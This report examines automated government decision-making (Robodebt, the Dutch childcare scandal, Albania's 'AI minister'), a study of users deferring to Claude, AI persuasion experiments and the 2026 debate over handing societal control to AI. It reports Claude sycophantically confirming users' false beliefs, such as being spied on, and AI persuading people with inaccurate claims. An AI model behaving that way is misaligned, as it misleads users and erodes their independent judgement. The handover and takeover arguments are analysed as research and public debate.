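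The scheme ended after legal aid lawyers took a case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful. APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, reports that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, and that Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised. This was about five years after the first legal warning.

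A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also examined the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, all of whom might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not.

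The software did its division correctly and stayed under human control. But the scheme removed caseworkers who might have noticed that a person had been out of work for half the year. Ministers and senior officials could then apply an unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people without the cooperation of hundreds of junior staff. Loyal AI soldiers would give a coup plotter a more extreme version of the same advantage, because the plotter would not need human soldiers to cooperate.

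### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials played a larger part in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their claims later. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the program treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk, and that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

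A high score could start an investigation, but the worst harm came from officials' later decisions. They read the law to mean that a parent who couldn't account for part of the childcare costs had no right to any benefit that year. A parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't prove a payment of a few hundred euros could have to repay the full €12,000. If officials decided that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused a normal repayment plan. Families lost homes and jobs, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

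Officials made some of the most notorious decisions without software. Fraud teams suspected particular childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group. The teams were under pressure from politicians, who had demanded toughness after the press exposed benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs in 2013. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority wrote that it was acting unlawfully and should compensate one group of parents, but her superiors didn't act on her advice.

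Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, eventually exposed the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Voters were able to judge it at the election two months later, though many victims would have wanted a different result: Rutte's party won and he led the next government.

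The program made the selection of families less fair and harder to question, but people set the severe punishment and could have softened it at any time without changing the software. The affair is sometimes described as an algorithm ruining families, which overstates the program's role.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The Dutch program had human reviewers, the usual remedy for bad automated decisions. Reviewers help only if they are willing and able to disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

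In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists gave the right answer about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were trained to read the scans and could check each suggestion against them, so they had a better chance of noticing a mistake than an official given an unexplained risk score.

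From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in less than 1% of cases. Clerks had little time and worried about having to justify a change to their supervisors, which would discourage them from correcting even an obvious mistake. The low figure doesn't by itself prove over-reliance, though, since the program might usually have been right. Poland scrapped the system in 2019 after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

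Other evidence is more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a person or a machine. Civil servants tested soon after the benefits affair did not show this bias, possibly because the affair had made them more careful. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, found the opposite of automation bias. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often stopped using it, although it was still more accurate than they were.

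How much people defer to a machine therefore seems to depend on their circumstances, especially whether they have seen it fail and what consequences they face for disagreeing with it. A law requiring a human to approve each decision would achieve little in an office like the Polish ones, and could make things worse if everyone assumed that the human had really checked.

### Albania's AI minister

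On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI program called Diella, from the Albanian word for sun, would be minister for public procurement. It would assess every bid for a government contract independently, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), and Rama promised tenders that were "100% free of corruption".

Albania has a serious corruption problem, which it must reduce to join the European Union. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama as saying that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, which matters in what he called a country of cousins. A program that applied published criteria to every bid might indeed leave less room for favours. But bidders would then have a reason to bribe the people who wrote the criteria and maintained the program.

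Diella had started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, ran it using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). A year after the announcement, ABC Color reported that Diella's procurement role was still in development and that no named person was legally responsible for it. The government's description, reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, gives Diella's title as minister of state for artificial intelligence and lists aims such as digitising documents, but doesn't mention tenders.

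AKSHI had meanwhile become the subject of a corruption case. Prosecutors suspect its leaders of rigging tenders, and its director was under house arrest by September 2026. According to 24 Ore's *OCCRP* (2026), a report on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, the suspect contracts did not include Diella's development. The accusations are unproven, but they illustrate the weakness in Rama's argument, since Diella has no relatives to favor but still depends on an agency whose managers do.

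Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party challenged Diella in the Constitutional Court. The president's decrees of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", but did not appoint Diella to any post. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), the opposition argued that only parliament, not a decree, could create a new kind of ministry.

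The court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It found that Diella was an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, so it could not be a minister, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). The court also said that using AI cannot create or transfer public powers, and that responsibility stays with the official who holds the power by law. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists further conditions, including human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with it.

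The government still won, because the court decided that the decrees were instructions to one person rather than general rules it could review, and that the 39 members had no standing to bring a dispute about the powers of state bodies. The court therefore never ruled on the merits, and the decrees remain in force. Two judges dissented. They thought that a minister must be a human who can bear political and legal responsibility, and that calling a program a minister was more than a matter of image.

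Legally, then, a company that loses a tender can hold a human official responsible, whatever part Diella played. It is unclear how much this would matter in practice, because Diella apparently hasn't decided any tenders. By November 2026 it was mainly a help desk. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that a new version was handling about 20,000 exchanges a day on e-Albania, and that Diella's avatar had appeared in a video presenting a plan to centralise procurement. The avatar's face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha, who says she agreed to their use for the portal but not for a minister. She is suing for €1 million, Ta Nea reports, and a court has let her case proceed but refused to suspend Diella in the meantime.

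Diella has a title but, so far, no legal authority or actual power. It is therefore poor evidence that machines are starting to govern, but it shows that a government can find it useful to say they are. If a future system did choose the winning bids, a prime minister could blame it when a contract went wrong, and voters might believe him even though the court had said that humans were responsible.

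### Why people could reverse the decisions

The Australian and Dutch victims often knew that the government was wrong, because they had payslips or bank statements and remembered when they had been out of work. The law also set a standard independent of the software, so a judge could check the software's decisions against it. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament outside the responsible departments kept asking questions. Stopping was easy once ministers wanted to, because Australia could drop averaging and keep paying benefits the next day.

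More capable systems could weaken each of these. Suppose an AI system wrongly accused 4,000 people, instead of the more than 400,000 wrongly accused by Robodebt. That would be a great improvement, but each victim would find it harder to get a hearing, because officials would have good reason to think that most complaints were mistaken. Journalists might never notice a pattern. The experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that people are cautious partly because they see errors, so they could trust a system that rarely erred too much when it was wrong.

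Decisions would also become harder to understand. Anyone can follow a division by 26 once somebody explains it, so Robodebt was obscure only because the government kept its method secret. A modern AI system might weigh thousands of details and then write a fluent explanation that isn't the real reason for its decision. Danaher's worry would then apply even to a completely open government. The software could also become harder to switch off. If a department no longer employed anyone who could assess a claim, nobody would get paid without it.

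Capable AI could also help people challenge these decisions. A good AI lawyer might have told a Robodebt victim within minutes that income averaging didn't prove a debt, including victims who would never have called a legal centre. It might also have spotted that hundreds of tribunal members and claimants were dealing with the same error. This would work best if the AI didn't belong to the department that sent the letter. Reversal would probably become harder if only the government had capable systems, and might become easier if citizens and courts had them too.

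The cases support the claim that handing over work can also hand over a good deal of authority, because a minister's power to change the policy is of little use to a citizen facing a decision that no official will reconsider. But the Australian and Dutch programs had no aims of their own and didn't resist correction, so they offer no evidence about AI takeover. Humans chose both policies, and other humans defended them for years.

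### The four questions

Ministers and officials made the binding decisions in Australia and the Netherlands. The software applied those decisions to individuals or selected which individuals to target, and for the person affected, this could be the decision that mattered. In Albania humans still decide, although they have given a program the title of minister.

Humans could overrule the software in all three countries, but the people who could overrule it for everyone were not the people it harmed. A Robodebt victim who knew how to appeal could get a single debt overturned. Only ministers could stop the debt letters, and they did so when a court case left them little choice.

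Australia and the Netherlands took the power back within about a decade of introducing the systems. They could cancel debts and pay compensation, but they could not bring back the people who had died or the years that families had lost. Albania has not yet handed over enough power to need to take any back. Its court has insisted on a way to suspend such systems, which would help if the government complies.

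Few people took part in the original decisions, and the people most affected were poor and had little influence even before the software was introduced. Many more people, from tribunal members to voters, helped undo those decisions. Having so many people involved mattered because several official checks failed in each country, and the victims needed only a few of the remaining checks to work.

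## People deferring to AI: a study of 1.5 million conversations

Robodebt ended partly because lawyers, tribunal members and journalists kept making up their own minds about it. People could lose some of that independence if they got into the habit of asking an AI what to believe, who is in the right and what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

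### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest.

- *Distorted beliefs.* A conversation with an AI leads them to think the site is poor scrubland, when in fact endangered species live there.
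- *Value judgements that are not their own.* They know the facts, but the conversation pressures them into putting economic needs above the forest, which they wouldn't otherwise do.
- *Actions out of line with their values.* They want to save the forest but are short of time, so they send the council a comment written by AI that doesn't express their view.

Distorted value judgements are the hardest of these to identify, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Someone who learns how many neighbours are out of work might sincerely decide that the jobs matter more. An observer would have to know the person's real values to call this a distortion, and a transcript rarely reveals them. Sharma and colleagues therefore measure the potential for disempowerment, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could disempower someone. They compare this to a doctor's control over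 a patient's treatment and over much of what the patient understands about it, which creates the potential for disempowerment even though a good doctor doesn't disempower patients.

The definition leaves out political power. A citizen under a dictator with an AI police force could understand his situation perfectly and act on his values as far as he could. By this definition, he would not be situationally disempowered, even though he would have no say in government.

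### How they classified the conversations

The sample came from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out those with little relevance, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion. A conversation counted as mild distortion of beliefs if Claude failed to correct a wrong statistic, and as severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

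As a check, a person rated 50 other conversations. Opus gave the same rating for 74% of them and came within one level for 96%. In a separate check, the small model wrongly set aside about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some distortion, so the published rates may be slightly too low.

### How common it was

The table uses approximate frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the research. The last column applies them to 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues assume for a large chatbot.

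| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

At a rate of less than one in a thousand, nearly 28 million conversations a year would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Fewer people would be involved, since one person may have many such conversations.

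About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, the most common subject. Conversations about society and culture matter most for self-government, and in some of them users asked Claude for moral verdicts on public figures and institutions.

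Claude's more common failure was agreeing too readily with what users already believed, which researchers call sycophancy; it seldom invented things. Some users said that ordinary events, such as a technical glitch, proved somebody was spying on them, and Claude told them they were right. Others asked whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude confidently said yes. When Claude distorted users' actions, it most often did so by writing complete scripts, such as messages to a romantic interest with instructions on when to send them. Users usually asked for this help and rarely argued with it, so they gave up their judgement themselves rather than losing it to an AI that sought control.

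Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". There were no signs of distorted value judgements in this sample, but someone whose values have shifted would probably not come back to report it.

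### Ratings and the trend over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down to study the trend. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

This might not mean that Claude's users in general became more deferential. Suppose 5% of rated conversations are worrying, or 50 of every 1,000. If Claude improves and 300 people no longer complain about simple mistakes, the same 50 conversations make up about 7% of the remaining 700. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and add that users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A shift towards riskier subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those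 subjects.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Their ratings fell below average when they seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed high when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. So a company that relied on ratings would notice some of the harm but miss cases where users didn't know they had been misled.

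Experiments support the finding that people like this treatment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Given a choice of styles, most preferred sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood rather than because its advice was better. After using it for three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

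Developers partly train AI on what people prefer, which could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 prompts invented to tempt Claude into a disempowering answer. Claude wrote 32 answers to each, and a preference model scored them much as human raters would. The top-scoring answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. This kind of training might therefore not encourage the behaviour, which is mildly reassuring, but it wouldn't remove it either.

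### How far to trust the figures

The figures come from one company's product, and people may use other chatbots quite differently. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that others could repeat the work elsewhere. Anthropic's involvement is also a reason for caution, although the findings don't make Claude look good. An Anthropic model judged the behaviour of Anthropic models, and it made some odd mistakes. For example, a category meant for users who treated the AI as their master also included users who made the AI call *them* "Master".

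The study analysed each conversation on its own, so it would usually have missed users who took Claude's advice and later regretted it. Conversely, many people presumably ask for a script and never use it. The study also has no comparison group. Friends also tell people that their former partners were awful, and nobody knows whether the same users would have judged better after talking to a friend, reading a horoscope or searching the web.

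### Does individual deference add up to a loss for society?

Sharma and colleagues connect these conversations to gradual disempowerment through work. They expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If the teams work faster or better than people without AI, employers would choose them even if their work reflects human values less faithfully. More and more of what the economy and culture produce would then drift away from what people value.

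The claim that human-AI teams will win is plausible. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people with AI generally did better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI is the better of the two, an employer has a reason to drop the human, so the period of human-AI teams could be short.

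The drift in values is harder to establish. The study found the most deference in people's private lives, and someone who lets Claude write a breakup message may not let it set a company's strategy. Competition should also correct some distortions, because a firm with false beliefs about its customers will lose them. But it won't correct an architect who designs a building that doesn't reflect her own values, since no customer leaves for that reason. The argument is therefore weakest for beliefs, where severe potential for distortion was most common, and strongest for value judgements, where the study found no sign of actual distortion in its main sample.

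The distortions would also have to point in the same direction. Imagine a town where 5,200 people support a new road and 4,800 oppose it, and conversations with AI change 500 minds. If 250 people switch each way, the result stays the same, but if all 500 switch from support to opposition, the road loses by 4,700 to 5,300. Since millions of people consult the same few models, a shared direction is quite possible. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with an opinionated AI expressed views closer to the AI's, and others in which AI made people's writing more alike.

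The argument describes how individual deference could weaken society's influence, but the data don't show that this is happening. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on it. For example, a worker can see the world accurately and hold to her own values but still lose her job to a machine.

### AI against expert persuaders

Somebody could also use AI to deliberately push many people in one direction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026), a study by researchers from Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested how well this might work in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the experiments on opinions, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed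 it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the selected groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the table, "shift" means the change in agreement compared with the control group.

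| Human persuaders | Number | Their shift (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Some of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. But when the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 normally and 12 under those limits. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were very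 bad at telling them apart.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation. A 1.9-point shift could still decide a close vote if it reached enough people, but the participants were paid to have a long conversation with a stranger, and most voters would not be. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

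Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could favour rich campaigns and governments, or the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. It could also help a small charity compete with a large one if it is cheap and widely available. Even then, if every party used the same model and it argued better for some policies than others, its developer would have influence over all of them.

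### Does loss of influence begin with culture?

Persuasion works on opinions people already know they hold. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that AI could also change the culture from which people get their values, and that gradual disempowerment would begin there. AI would make more of the stories and music, choose more of what people see, and replace more of the friends and advisers who help them work out what they think. Voters whose values had shifted would choose different politicians, who would regulate the economy differently and perhaps encourage even more use of AI.

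Sahoo calls this loss self-concealing. People notice if they can't find work, but they judge their culture by values it gave them, so they might welcome a change they would once have resisted. The users who adopted false beliefs and kept giving Claude good ratings are a small example of a loss that people don't notice.

*Memetic Capture* contains no new data, however, and the main precedent it cites counts against it. Sahoo writes that social media algorithms radicalised politics and shifted elections within a decade. That is disputed. When Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election, they found no significant change in political polarisation. And if Sahoo is right about the harm, people noticed it. They have argued about it for years, and Australia now bars children under 16 from having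 accounts on major platforms. The theory may also become untestable if both complaints and contentment count as evidence for it.

Sahoo proposes an index to measure human influence over culture. One component is the share of social time people spend with other people, so someone who talks to friends for three hours and to an AI for one would score 0.75. This would be useful to know, but an hour of flattery from an AI would lower the score as much as an hour in which an AI helped a lonely person join a choir.

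### Evidence that AI can help people think for themselves

AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Claude, by contrast, sometimes strengthened the beliefs of users who thought somebody was spying on them. AI can use its ability to supply facts quickly for either purpose, and Costello and other colleagues have since found that it can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

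Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found in 2026 that talking to AI about ordinary political questions increased people's knowledge as much as searching the internet themselves. This should reassure anyone worried that chatbots will leave voters ignorant.

People who use AI every day often say it makes them more independent. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and found that they consistently linked AI to gains in their own agency. Several of the researchers work at Google. The users' accounts deserve some weight, because people know things about their lives that a transcript doesn't contain. A shy employee who uses AI to prepare for a difficult meeting may well be acting on her own values when she otherwise wouldn't. But the ratings of Claude suggest that people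 can feel helped while they are being misled, so studies that measure what people know or decide are stronger evidence than studies of how they feel.

Overall, the evidence doesn't suggest that AI generally makes people's judgement worse. Its effect depends a good deal on whether it tells them things they would rather not hear, and companies have a commercial reason to make it agreeable.

### The four questions

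In these conversations, no one made a decision that binds society. People still voted, gave money and ended relationships themselves, even if they sometimes followed an AI's script. Following a script would matter more if the person asking were a minister. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament already use AI to write speeches.

Anyone can overrule a chatbot by ignoring its answer, but someone who believes a false answer has no reason to. Hackenburg's participants mostly couldn't tell when a claim was wrong, so they would have needed another source to check it against.

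Individuals can start relying on their own judgement again by closing the app, and AI's persuasive effect fades, which suggests that many of their opinions would return to what they were. Recovery would be harder for a whole society if people had stopped asking friends, newspapers or experts for advice and those alternatives had declined.

The few companies that train the most popular AI models could gain influence over what millions of voters believe without those voters' agreement, even though everybody who talks to an AI formally keeps an equal share in public decisions.

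## Giving AI control by choice: the handover dispute of 2026

In a handover, humans would deliberately grant AI systems lasting authority over how society is run. Humans make no such choice in a takeover or in gradual disempowerment. After a handover, society would have much less freedom to change course than a person who regrets following a chatbot's advice and can ignore it next time.

Handover also differs from letting AI do a job. A city that lets software time its traffic lights has automated a task, and the council can buy different software next year. The city would have handed over authority if it let an AI decide which roads to build, whom to tax for them and whether the council could ever replace the AI. Many arrangements fall in between, such as one in which the council could reject the AI's plans but never did.

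*Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, distinguishes handoverists from successionists, with whom critics sometimes confuse them. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if it kills people or overrides their interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible. He sees the state as a service provider, so he would judge a robot legislator, like a robot garbage collector, by whether it did the job better than a human.

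The comparison omits that a household can complain to the government about a bad garbage collector, while the only remedy for a bad government is to remove it. How much of that power people would keep after handing control to AI depends on the kind of handover.

### Five versions

Alexander describes five handovers, starting with the weakest, which he calls Kemalist AI after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. He shares the worry about AI-enabled coups, since whoever commanded the AI soldiers could take over. If several officials had to approve each order, they could still conspire to seize power. Requiring approval from 51% of voters, each with a personal cryptographic key, might work, but he doubts that anybody would set it up. He would therefore align the AI soldiers to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. He counts this as a handover because the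 government would ultimately rest on what the machines valued. He adds that governments already rest on what soldiers value, and that the AI version is "just more final".

This is close to Davidson and colleagues' proposal that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups. But an AI that only refuses orders leaves people to run the country, while one that acts to protect democracy must also judge when democracy is in danger. The Turkish precedent isn't encouraging, because Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

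In the version called President Claude, a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. Alexander imagines the 2028 American election with four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned Claude 10, which cannot lie, has no self-interest and defers to the public when it should. He thinks fifty more years of decline in American politics would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation, and he asks whether anyone would choose that just because the better candidate is an AI.

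The thought experiment assumes away most of what people disagree about, since real voters couldn't confirm that Claude 10 fitted the description. Legally, though, the handover is fairly mild, because an AI president that left office after losing an election would not have lasting authority. The worry is that it might be unable to lose, given that AI has already proved more persuasive than champion debaters.

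The third version is a "Parliament of Angels", in which every citizen has an AI representative. People would train theirs by writing essays, answering a questionnaire or naming a pundit they mostly agree with. Each representative would negotiate with the others and vote as its owner would if they had more knowledge and thousands of hours to spare. Alexander wants to avoid both corrupt politicians and the problems of direct democracy. He complains that interest groups in California keep proposing ballot measures with attractive names that hide large payments to the groups themselves.

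This version keeps the most human sovereignty in principle, because citizens could override their representatives. In practice, it would depend on how many people bothered to do so. The Polish job-centre clerks discussed earlier, who were paid to check a program's decisions, changed fewer than 1% of them. A shared slant in the underlying AI model could also reverse close votes. If it led the representatives of 3% of voters to switch wrongly from yes to no, a proposal that should have passed by 51% to 49% would fail by 48% to 52%.

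*AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Michael Parekh, 2026) lists the other two versions as "Night Watchman" and "God". Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" for a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. An AI with that job would leave most of life to humans, but they would depend on it to stay within its limits, because it would control the use of force.

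The "God" version has no such limits. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" (quoted in Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*). He suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, thinks he favours this version, though she isn't certain she has understood him correctly.

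Someone could want AI soldiers that refuse to serve a dictator and also be horrified by an AI god, without contradicting themselves. In the public argument that followed, people mostly used one word for both ideas.

### The argument in October and November

In his Harvard lecture on 22 October, Dean Ball attacked a silent consensus that humans will inevitably forfeit their primacy, or that it is very hard to describe a future in which they keep it. Hyperdimensional explains that the consensus is only this belief, not a secret plan, and that not everyone who shares it likes it. Ball describes the same competitive pressure as Kulveit and colleagues, and says it could lead owners to leave their companies to AI.

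That pressure helps explain why somebody might support a handover. A person who expects humans to lose control anyway might prefer to give it up on good terms, while humans can still choose who gets it. Ball rejects this. He says a citizen doesn't lose his standing because his neighbour has better judgement, and sees no reason why a clever machine should change that. But he admits that it is difficult to say how humans would stay in charge alongside far more capable machines, and he doesn't avoid the difficulty by calling AI a mere tool.

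Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position in a post at the start of November. He wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

Teslo published her essay on 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI god was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option after superintelligence, and that it was much better than everybody dying. Teslo says she has often met this attitude. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, and thinks the promised utopia looks more like a dystopia. Five days later, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley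 wrote on X that everyone thinking about AI should learn the word "handoverism".

On 18 November, Altman appeared with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he said they both thought gradually handing control to AI was a terrible idea, although they differed on how to prevent it. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he wanted companies to guard against both accidental and intentional handovers and to take competitive pressure into account. Accidents matter because a company could sincerely oppose a handover and still drift into one.

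Two days later the mathematician Levent Alpoge said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, treated it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. On 22 November he wrote that society "should not be okay with a 'handover'" to AI, in a post quoted by TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He also found it hard to imagine humans controlling something a thousand times smarter than them in every field. He thought a better future would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", but, as The Free Press Journal notes, he didn't say whether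 Meta was on that path.

The Axios report of 25 November linked the idea to Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report relied on unnamed people who described a consensus for handover among some employees associated with Dario Amodei. Anthropic disputes this. A spokesperson said that Amodei had repeatedly supported human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

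Outsiders can't tell how common the view is at Anthropic. Axios also cited a slide, several years old and made public through litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* repeated the detail. A document is better evidence than an anonymous account, but one old slide doesn't show how many people agreed with it. Rival companies also had reasons to keep their distance, as some worried privately that talk of ceding control would make politicians more hostile to the industry.

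Amodei's reply compared government by AI to autocracy. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if this were true, people should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

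The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* notes that Amodei did not address some earlier remarks. In February he had said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which fits his distinction between doing tasks and governing. His reply is harder to reconcile with a prediction from late 2024 that AI systems would be the leaders and would order humans around, although predicting something is different from wanting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed Amodei's statements closely, writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the denial matches what Amodei has consistently said in public.

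By the end of November, leading figures at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all rejected handover under their own names. They could all be sincere and a handover could still happen, if each expected the others to keep going.

### Why somebody would choose it

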